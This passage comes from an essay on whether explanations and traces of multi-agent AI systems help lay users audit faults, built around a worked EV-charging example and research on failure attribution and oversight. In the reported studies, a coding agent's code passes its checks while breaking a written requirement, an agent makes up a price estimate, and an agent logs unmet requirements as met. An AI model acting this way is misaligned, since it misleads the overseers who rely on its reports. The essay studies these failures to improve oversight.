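The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Participants using DiLLS did especially well at noticing poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot one log entry at a time. However, Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not say how many of the reported failures were real. The greater agreement may not mean greater accuracy either, because DiLLS marks the same actions as failed for everyone, and its users would tend to agree even where the marking was wrong.

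For example, one participant opened the detailed record and found that the agents had repeated an earlier, unsuccessful search, yet the system had classed the new attempt as progress. A summary for household D would need to give access to the original entries, because the household might otherwise stop checking at a line such as "D's request processed correctly". The household would also have less experience and preparation than these participants, who were experienced developers and had 20 minutes of instruction and practice before they started.

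A timeline is simpler and suits a question such as when D's request arrived. It is less suited to finding causes, because related steps may be far apart, with unrelated work between them. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, linking steps where one agent handed work to another or where the same distinctive figure or phrase reappears. In the multi-agent runs from one large collection, this cut the record to 40% of its original length. A language model found the decisive mistake more often with the shortened record than with the full one.

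Luo and colleagues tested this on language models, not human readers, but a reader could trace D's case in a similar way. They would start from 0 kWh and go to the ranking, then to the 10 pence in it, then to the belief about tomorrow's driving. But if a step has no recorded link, it drops out of the detailed record, and under the method's design the model can then no longer identify it as the cause.

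The household could also ask questions and get answers drawn from the trace. If it asked "Why did we get nothing?", the answer might cite the ranking and offer the entries behind it. But the household would have to know what to ask, whereas a summary can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### What builders mean by transparency

People who build these systems disagree about what to show, and to whom. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters of multiagent systems based on language models, all employees of one large technology company. Eight had technical jobs, and five worked in other roles, such as product management or design. All had built at least a prototype, so the study covers what builders want and what they think other people want.

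Some participants understood transparency as being able to inspect the inside of the system to fix it. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because that was where "corruption could happen". Another asked for an audit log of what information the agents fetched, how they chose their tools and how they affected one another. Others wanted a clear statement of what a system cannot do, or enough published code for outsiders to reproduce its results. Participants also disagreed about how to display what agents do. One would show agents that talk in a group as a group chat and a business process as a diagram with arrows, while another objected that not everything is a conversation.

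Several participants would give developers the detailed record and users a higher-level summary, and one thought it was too early for transparency aimed at users. This split is close to Stein and Yazdanpanah's division between developers and end users, and it has the same weakness for D, whose mistake is in a detail. However, one participant suggested step-by-step records that users could also follow.

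The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One interviewee thought that organisations first want proof that a system works, and ask for transparency only once they depend on it. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late for D, since nobody can recover messages that the system never stored.

### Explaining D's result without exposing C

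The 20-pence threshold that lets D spot its agent's mistake is also the figure C's agent reported. By disclosing it, the operator tells D how much another household valued its electricity. With only four households, D may be able to guess which one. D might then infer from the figure that C's family is staying at home the next day or is short of money.

The operator could give D a range instead of the exact threshold. If D were told that the threshold lay between 15 and 25 pence, it would still know that its true value of 28 pence was high enough, but it would learn less about C. Alternatively, D could ask how much it would have received at 28 pence. The answer, "8 kWh", would reveal only that the threshold was below 28 pence.

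Repeated questions would undo that protection. If reports are whole numbers of pence from 1 to 32, D could identify C's report in five questions by asking about a value near the middle of the remaining range each time, so that each answer rules out half the possibilities. The operator would have to limit such questions, but a strict limit would also hamper an honest household that wanted to test several explanations.

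Alternatively, an independent auditor could see all four requests and tell D only whether the program applied the rule correctly. This protects C better, but D has to trust the auditor, and confirmation that the rule was applied correctly would not reveal D's problem. D also needs its own agent's report and the reasons for it, which are easy to disclose because they contain nobody else's data.

The trace threatens privacy, because months of charging requests show when people are away. But deleting it would remove evidence of privacy violations. To find such violations, one of the builders whom Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted to trace how agents used data. A sensible compromise would be to keep each household's private reasons with its own agent and record only the request, the rule and the result in the operator's log. An auditor could then get the rest from D with D's permission.

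### Dividing an outcome among its causes

A trace shows what happened before D's car stayed empty, but much of what it shows had no effect on that outcome. Attribution means deciding how much each agent or rule contributed. The basic method is a counterfactual test, in which someone changes one thing, keeps everything before it the same, and checks whether the outcome changes.

Zhang and colleagues call an agent's action at a particular step of a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to suit, would make the run succeed. If several actions meet this definition, the researchers select the earliest.

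In the charging scheme, what caused D's failure depends on how failure is defined. D got nothing partly because its agent reported 10 pence instead of 28, and partly because the scheme did not guarantee each household a minimum of, say, 4 kWh. If failure means getting less than the 8 kWh D asked for, correcting the report would fix it but adding the guarantee would not, so D's agent is the only cause. If failure means getting nothing, either change would fix it, and the earliest cause is the scheme's rule, which the operator wrote before the night began. An operator that could choose the definition would have good reason to choose the first one.

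Measuring the shortfall in kilowatt-hours avoids this all-or-nothing choice. With a guarantee, the program would first give every household 4 kWh, then share out the remaining 14 kWh according to reported value. There are four cases to compare.

| D's report | Guaranteed minimum | A | B | C | D | D's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pence | 4 kWh | 12 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 pence | 4 kWh | 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
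| 28 pence | None | 12 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 pence | None | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

On the actual night, shown in the last row, D lost 8 kWh. Correcting the report would have prevented all 8, and adding the guarantee would have prevented 4, which adds up to more than D lost. Compared with the first row, the misreport alone makes D lose 4 kWh and the missing guarantee alone makes it lose nothing, which accounts for only half the loss. The two causes interact, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is present.

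The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages over these possibilities. For a set of *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of causes that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of causes in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the shortfall when those causes are present and the others are absent. The second bracket is the amount added to the shortfall when *i* joins the causes in *S*. The first bracket weights that amount by the probability that exactly the causes in *S* come before *i* when all the causes are put in random order.

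Two causes have two possible orders, each with a weight of ½. If the misreport comes first, it adds 4 kWh, and the missing guarantee then adds another 4. If the missing guarantee comes first, it adds nothing, and the misreport then adds 8.

- Misreport: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (8 − 0) = 6 kWh
- Missing guarantee: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (8 − 4) = 2 kWh

The shares now add up to the 8 kWh that D lost, but they still depend on choices made before the calculation. With a guarantee of 2 kWh, the misreport alone would cost D 6 kWh, and the shares would be 7 kWh for the misreport and 1 kWh for the missing guarantee. The list of causes matters even more. If someone adds the shortage of electricity as a third cause, because a supply of 40 kWh would have met every request, the misreport and the shortage get 3⅓ kWh each and the missing guarantee gets 1⅓. The operator's rule then appears to account for a sixth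 of the loss instead of a quarter, even though nothing about the night has changed. An auditor should therefore publish the list of causes and the alternatives used for comparison along with the shares.

The number of cases also grows quickly, because *n* causes require up to 2<sup>n</sup>. Ten causes need up to 1,024 runs, and fifty steps would need more than a thousand trillion, so when a run has many steps, an auditor can only estimate the shares from a sample. The charging rule involves no chance, so one run of each case is enough, but an agent based on a language model may act differently when rerun with the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents open-source software that reruns a chosen step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The software can also estimate Shapley values for steps that interact. The method did well in artificial cases with known causes,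 a necessary check but an easier one than a real failure.

### From causation to blame

The calculation attributes 6 kWh, three quarters of the total, to D's report, but this doesn't mean that D is three quarters to blame. Several parties might be responsible for that report. D's household may have told its agent that nobody would drive and then changed its plans, or the company that made the agent may have trained it to cut bills whatever the consequences. The result is 6 kWh in both cases because the calculation doesn't include what anyone knew, could have done or had promised.

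The same goes for the other 2 kWh. The operator broke a promise if it advertised a guaranteed minimum and left it out of the program, but it followed the households' wishes if they had considered a guarantee and voted against it. Even calling the missing guarantee a cause assumes that a guarantee was reasonable to expect. The scheme also lacked a spare battery and a second power line, but nobody listed those as causes.

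Formal models of responsibility are meant to capture some of these differences. Yazdanpanah, Williams and Stein, in *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI*, distinguish backward-looking models from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking model is used to analyse records of past behaviour, identify who might be liable for a harm, and measure how responsible each agent was. Their example, from Mehdi Dastani and Yazdanpanah's *Responsibility of AI Systems* (2022), is an autonomous vehicle that causes an accident. An investigator would ask whether the vehicle was at fault, whether its software or hardware malfunctioned, and whether the manufacturer had failed to build in adequate protection against harm. The last question resembles the one about the missing guarantee, where every component may have worked as designed.

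A forward-looking model is used before release to assess whether the agents can deliver their tasks, whether harmful states are likely, and who will be accountable if something goes wrong. The operator could have simulated a night on which one agent reports too low a value, and found that a household might get nothing. If it did so and launched the scheme anyway, it deserves more blame than its 2 kWh alone would justify. Yazdanpanah and colleagues intend these models to help courts by reducing the number of scenarios judges must consider. Their short paper outlines the approach without testing it, and people would still judge legal and ethical responsibility.

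### Automating the search

All of this takes time and skill, so researchers have tried to get language models to do the attribution. Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multiagent systems that were trying to answer difficult factual questions. Algorithms designed most of the systems, and the rest of the runs came from Magentic-One, which was designed by hand. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They needed about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first judgments.

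Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the mistake in a log by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than guessing.

Results had improved considerably by 2026. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how an error spreads from step to step, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and then ask a model which correction would have made the run succeed. Luo and colleagues tested their backward-linking method on Who&When and on LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps.

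| Study and test | Correct answer to the task supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, best results | Average of both | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When, hand-crafted system | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When, algorithm-designed systems | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, Who&When, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
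| Luo and colleagues, Who&When, with GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, LongRCA, with GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Other papers report higher scores. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches 72.3% on agents and 50.0% on steps by filtering out irrelevant material and then applying an existing method to the rest. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model for attribution and reached 81.0% and 63.3%, though on a different collection of runs. The scores can't be compared directly because the studies differ in their test data, their models and the information they supply.

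Better language models explain only part of the progress. For long traces, how the evidence is arranged also seems to matter a great deal. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, as in one of the 2025 methods, it found the right step in 39.7% of the algorithm-designed runs, which average fewer than nine steps. On the hand-crafted system's runs, which average about 52 steps, it found the right step in only 3.4%. With the reorganised record, the same model reached 32.8% on those longer runs.

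A method can also score well because of where the decisive steps fall in the data. If the decisive step is usually the last one, a program that always picks the last step will do well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends scoring three such rules (always pick the first, middle or last step) and reporting how far a method beats the best of them. Random guessing also finds the right step 19.1% of the time in the algorithm-designed runs, but only 4.2% in the hand-crafted ones, according to Liao and colleagues' figures.

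The answer key has a deeper problem because Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would happen after a correction, but their experts identified errors by reading and discussion. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished record cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. D's agent might report 10 pence every night, including nights when supply is plentiful and D gets a full charge. Only rerunning the night in question with a report of 28 pence would show what effect the original report had.

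A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, does use reruns. It replays a run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts one error, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. These causes are more certain, though mistakes that researchers insert may differ from those that agents make on their own. *ReplayRCA* gives credit for a diagnosis if acting on it repairs the run, even if it does not identify the earliest cause. That would suit D, which mainly wants its car charged the next night.

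These scores don't measure how well the tools would work on the charging scheme. The agents in Who&When cooperate on one task and an investigator can see the whole log, whereas the four households have competing interests and private data, and D's zero was not a wrong answer to a question. The benchmark also requires a tool to attribute each failure to one agent and one step. That answer could be D's agent, but not a missing guarantee, because no agent made a mistake by following the rule. A tool built for this benchmark would therefore tend to attribute the outcome to D's agent and overlook the operator's rule. It could still help by suggesting where to look first, as long as someone then reruns the allocation.

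### Asking the agents who was responsible

Asking the agents themselves would take less work, and people may be tempted to believe the answers because they come from the parties that acted. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents' judgments of credit and blame relate to their behaviour. In the study, 800 agents played a foraging game in pairs. Each agent chose one of nine locations, where larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The study compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

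People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, although the agents did so less. People whose choices gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that how the agents assigned responsibility was largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise, and they warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

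Agents attributed more responsibility to themselves when they had chosen the riskier location, much as people did. After an attack, this effect weakened among the agents but strengthened among the people. That is unfortunate for auditing, which is most needed after something has gone wrong. The evidence is still narrow, since all the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with attitudes to risk that the researchers had assigned, and the correlation was modest even among people. The study also did not test whether an agent can correctly identify the cause of a failure.

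The result is further reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer. It is also relevant to summaries like those in DiLLS, which partly depend on the system's own assessment of its progress. If D's agent gives its own report as the cause of the empty car, the household can treat that as a lead and ask the operator to rerun the night with 28 pence instead of 10.

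## Whether explanations help non-experts find faults

Suppose the operator fully explains the empty car to D's household, giving the scheme's purpose, the 20-pence threshold and the 10 pence that D's agent reported. The household might simply feel informed. It might learn to predict that the car will be empty whenever its agent reports less than the neighbours' agents. It might notice that the 10 pence is wrong. Or it might go on to act correctly, by changing what its agent reports instead of complaining about the operator's program, which worked as designed.

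Only noticing the error and acting correctly on it count as auditing. A household can predict every allocation and still never question the 10 pence. Studies often measure something easier, such as how satisfying people find an explanation, as in the experiments on vehicles. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues thought it more promising to ask people to predict an AI's decisions or look for its bugs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, and lists several earlier experiments that measured only reliance.

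### Agreeing more without judging better

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each participant looked at 16 adverts, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, advised them on every car. The researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right three-quarters of the time, as judged by three automotive experts.

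One group saw only the overall advice. A second group also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, a kind of component explanation. A third group saw the overall advice with a written reason, and a fourth saw all three conclusions with a reason for each.

| What people saw | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
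| Overall advice only | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and component conclusions | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and a reason | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| All conclusions, each with a reason | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Written reasons raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points on average (p = 0.025, one-sided), because people accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time with reasons, 69.9% without). People rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The component conclusions made people less likely to reject wrong advice, with rejections falling from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04).

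People who can spot errors should reject wrong advice much more often than correct advice. Before rounding, the gap between those two rates is 11.6 points in the first row and 12.8 in the last, so the fullest display improved decisions almost entirely by making people agree with the advice more often. Someone who always followed the advice would have found no faults, yet would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

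Whether agreeing more helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. From the first row to the last, acceptance of correct advice rose by 9.6 points and rejection of wrong advice fell by 8.4. If *q* is the share of advice that is wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by

(1 − *q*) × 9.6 − *q* × 8.4

At *q* = 0.25 this gives the observed gain of 5.1 points. The gain falls to zero at about *q* = 0.53, and above that the display would make decisions worse if people kept behaving the same way. Few operators would run a system that is wrong so often, but errors are likely to be more common among the cases people audit, because people tend to start auditing when an outcome looks odd to them.

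The component conclusions affected people's decisions only when those conclusions agreed with each other. People took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Disagreement carried no information in this experiment, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment does not show whether they would use disagreement in a system where it does signal an error.

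The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) also found that people who had AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no AI support, but explanations added little to the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. These averages measure task performance, which can rise, as it did with the cars, without anyone getting better at finding mistakes.

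### Missing mistakes in plans and logs

An agent that acts in several steps may show a plan beforehand and a log afterwards, which gives people more to check than a single piece of advice. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, and participants judged whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws.

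About half of the participants (127 people) could not edit the plans. Averaged across tasks, they trusted good and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time, so reading the plans evidently did not help them tell the two apart. Some of this trust was reasonable because a flawed plan could still work, and on one task the flawed plan led to the correct result in more than 70% of cases. But another flawed plan combined two actions into one step, which made the agent miss a transaction. About 84% of these participants trusted that plan, although it never worked without editing.

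The experiment varied how much people could intervene, but every group had a plan, so it cannot show whether the plans made people more or less trusting. The flawed plans also all came from the riskier tasks. Still, the experiment tested lay people directly, and it suggests that giving them a readable plan does little to help them find its mistakes.

People do not do much better when they check an agent's work afterwards. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated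 their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The six beginners, who are most like the citizens in the charging scheme, fixed 17% of their hidden defects, compared with 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. How thoroughly people felt they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than how confident they were. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed another, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. That difference may partly reflect the extra work of fixing it, so it is hard to say how well feeling less thorough could warn people that they had missed something.

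An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If D reacted the same way, one empty car might lead D to check the next night's report carefully, but D would stop checking after a few normal nights.

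Better displays can make checking faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display for an agent that searches the web. It listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what the agent had assumed. Clicking an item led to the relevant part of the log. In the final study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers with this display and with the ordinary log.

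| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time when they correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is a standardised effect of 0.18, which is very small and, with 12 participants, could easily be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is much larger, at 0.85, though its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to it. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't. These participants knew more about agents than most citizens do, and a household with less experience would probably find false ticks at least as reassuring.

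Supervising an agent can also narrow what people notice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages that manipulate their users, for instance into buying something they do not want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Thirteen participants also said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

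### Noticing a fault and putting it right

People who notice a fault may still be unable to correct it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

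He et al. measured correction on a larger scale by letting some participants edit the agent's plan and some change its actions while it carried out the plan.

| Problem | What people could change | Correct results if they could not | Correct results if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two actions into one step | The plan | 0% | 10–13% |
| The plan was good, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | The agent's actions | 3–6% | 22–23% |
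| The plan was good and the agent usually followed it correctly | The plan | 89–95% | 75–82% |

Being able to intervene helped when something was wrong, but most people still ended up with the wrong result. When nothing was wrong, people who edited the plan sometimes broke it. This matters for D because an explanation that encourages a household to change its agent's settings will do harm if the household cannot tell a bad report from a good one.

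Another way to limit harm is to control which mistakes reach people. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. Reducing the number of bad actions is useful, but it does not improve people's ability to audit the agents.

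### Explanations that mislead

Psychologists identified some of the reasons for these failures before modern AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Explainable AI can create the same illusion, as He and colleagues point out. A household that has read "the scheme serves the highest value first" may think it understands why its car is empty, until a neighbour asks where the value came from.

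Empty explanations can also persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. People agreed almost as often when the person said "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason, as when the person claimed to be in a rush. This held only for small favours; for larger ones, the empty reason was no more effective than giving none. The experiment measured compliance with a person, not trust in a machine, but something similar happened when people checked the web agent. Some justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the display showed supporting evidence, or that the agent's process looked reasonable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

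An operator can exploit these habits. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for explanations that make an unfair system look fair. Such an explanation can be right about most decisions. Suppose the operator's program secretly adds 5 pence to the reported value of any household on its premium tariff, and that A and B are on that tariff. On the night D's car stayed empty, the program would have ranked A at 35 pence, B at 30, C at 20 and D at 10. The bonus doesn't change the order, so "highest reported value first" matches all four allocations.

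The bonus changes the order only when a premium household's report is less than 5 pence below another household's. If C reported 27 pence one night and B reported 25, the program would serve B first. C would learn that it ranked below B, but would have no reason to object unless it also knew B's report. The operator could truthfully claim that its stated rule reproduces the allocations on nearly every night. To find the bonus, somebody would have to compare different households' cases on nights when their reports were close.

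The experiments above provide little evidence about whether explanations help people spot unfair rules, because the car prices, the agents' plans and the coding tasks all had answers that experts could determine in advance. An unfair rule may produce no wrong answer by the operator's own standard, and people may disagree about whether it is unfair even when they know exactly what it does.

### Persuading people and equipping them

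Park and Singh's food-bank study, in the proceedings edited by Du and colleagues, shows how easily an explanation can be used for something other than finding faults. Park and Singh hoped their message would arouse empathy, but it barely changed how often people accepted a substitute (62.5% without it, 63.7% with it, p = 0.7). Mean satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either (3.57 without it, 3.43 with it, p = 0.193). The abstract nevertheless claims that persuasive messages "can promote prosociality and empathy".

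Park and Singh suggest that the message was too weak or too generic. In a survey at the end of the study, almost all respondents said they would very probably reverse a refusal if they knew that accepting would help others, unless they had strong dietary restrictions. These answers fit poorly with the acceptance rates, which is another reason why researchers should not rely on what people say an explanation would do for them.

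A more persuasive message would not necessarily have been a better explanation. To persuade a household to accept rice, a food bank might write that this will leave milk for a family with small children. To let the household question the suggestion, it would also have to state how much milk was left, which rule decided who got it and how to object if the household has small children too. The household might still accept the rice, but it could recognise a mistake.

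Acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish persuasion from this kind of help. Suppose half of the suggested substitutes suit the household. A persuasive message might raise acceptance of both suitable and unsuitable substitutes by 10 points. A message that helps people tell them apart might raise acceptance of the suitable ones by 10 points and lower acceptance of the others by 10, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Only the second message would help an auditor, but it would look like a failure if judged by overall acceptance. Researchers have to know which suggestions are bad and measure acceptance of those separately, as Mishra and colleagues did with their cars.

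### Questions, predictions and actions

Defenders of explanations can object that most of these experiments gave people a fixed text and asked for a verdict, whereas people normally understand things by asking questions. The evidence for interactive questioning is encouraging but limited. In the planning study, people who asked the language model more questions tended to make better plans, but they were not looking for faults. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision, then discussed with the system any points of conflict. They became better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice than people who received conventional explanations.

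Talking with an AI does not guarantee that people will scrutinize its work. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could question the coding agent at any time, yet they left 43 of 71 hidden defects in place. In the researchers' preliminary interviews, one regular user described long exchanges with an AI that were mostly "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A household could talk to its agent in the same way for years. Conversation probably helped in the experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite because it brought out disagreements between the person and the system, which an ordinary chat may never do.

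Another approach has people make their own prediction before they see the answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of methods that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces people's reliance on wrong advice but takes more effort. The approach would suit D well. The agent could ask what a kilowatt-hour was worth to the household that night before showing its own figure, so that 28 pence would appear next to 10. But few households would want to answer such a question every evening, so the agent might ask only after an unusual result. Researchers should also check that people do not just reject more advice of every kind, since that would reduce reliance on wrong advice without improving anyone's judgment.

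The remaining proposal is to connect each explanation to something people can do. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) argue that researchers should judge explanations by the actions they make possible. From earlier surveys they identified ten kinds of information that explanations can contain, and matched them to actions such as contesting a decision, reporting a bias or requesting an audit. At most two of the papers they examined included information about who is responsible for a model, although people need it to know where to send a complaint. Mansi and Riedl did not test the framework on users. The study by He and colleagues supports it in part, since letting people change a plan corrected some bad results, but it also shows that people can have an action available without knowing when to use it.

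### Where explanations have helped

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them against something they know independently. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which this ability predicted people's reliance on AI better than the presence of an explanation did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who used the underlying evidence to decide tended to rely less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. These were correlations, so people who already trusted the AI may have preferred its explanations, and the correlation for explanations was small (0.26). D's household can check an explanation against what it knows a charged car is worth to it, but it has no independent knowledge of whether the operator ranked the requests correctly.

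Explanations can also help people spot wrong answers when the explanations contain visible inconsistencies. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. But a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may contain no inconsistencies, and they are likely to appear less often as language models get better at writing.

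*Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how much more often people followed an AI's correct suggestions than its wrong ones. Showing how certain the AI was increased this difference, but textual explanations had no significant effect on it. Showing certainty helps only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong, and D's agent could be quite certain of its 10 pence.

The same explanation may also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, explanations of the individual decision reduced overreliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. Expertise may matter as well. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments, with experts who earned rewards for performance, in which explanations of the AI's logic made the experts' confidence more accurate. Neither result supports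 giving everyone the same explanation, and the second may not apply to lay people.

None of these experiments directly compared how well purpose explanations and component explanations help people find faults. The closest is a small study that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran while developing their display, in which 12 technology workers used three kinds of summary of a web agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list partly resembles a purpose explanation because it states what the result should achieve. But it covers only one answer and does not explain why an operator set up the system. Each kind of summary also came with different tasks, which may account for the difference in results.

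A proper comparison would need at least two kinds of fault. A component explanation should help D's household find the mistaken 10 pence, while a purpose explanation should help it recognise a rule that doesn't do what the operator promised. If researchers tested both explanations on a mix of these faults and reported only the average, the two advantages could cancel out, and the choice of explanation would seem to make no difference.

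## Audits carried out by users

Most people in these experiments worked alone, on cases where the researchers already knew the right answer. Outside the laboratory, users sometimes find faults that nobody had thought to test for, often by comparing their experiences. A user audit is a search for faults in an AI system by users or affected people who are not AI specialists. It may start when someone finds a fault by chance, or when a researcher, a union or the system's operator recruits auditors and gives them tools.

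### Faults found in everyday use

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied what happens after users discover a problem by chance. They use the term "everyday auditing" for the ways people detect, investigate and understand harmful behaviour in a system they use day to day. It has four stages: someone notices a problem, word spreads, people form and test hypotheses, and ideally somebody fixes the problem, though some audits end before that stage.

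One such audit began with a video call in which Zoom's software failed to recognise a Black man's face and erased him from the picture. His colleague Colin Madland, a researcher, posted an image of the two of them on Twitter. Twitter's software then cropped the image so that only Madland, who is white, was visible. When he posted about that, other users began testing the cropping program with their own pictures. They built on one another's results, and some offered counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it, but people used it in ways the testers had not anticipated.

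Twitter ran new tests and published the results in 2021. They showed a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. The company stopped cropping pictures this way in its phone apps. Another everyday audit of the same program had started when it cropped out the heads of both women in a picture of two women and two men. Users were right about that picture, but it was misleading as an example because the program favoured women on average.

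Shen and colleagues argue that users find faults developers miss partly because developers have cultural blind spots and some faults appear only in particular settings. One team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from a program that captions images, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. However, Shen and colleagues chose cases that had already attracted attention. Audits that end after a few posts leave little trace, so these cases cannot show how often everyday auditing succeeds.

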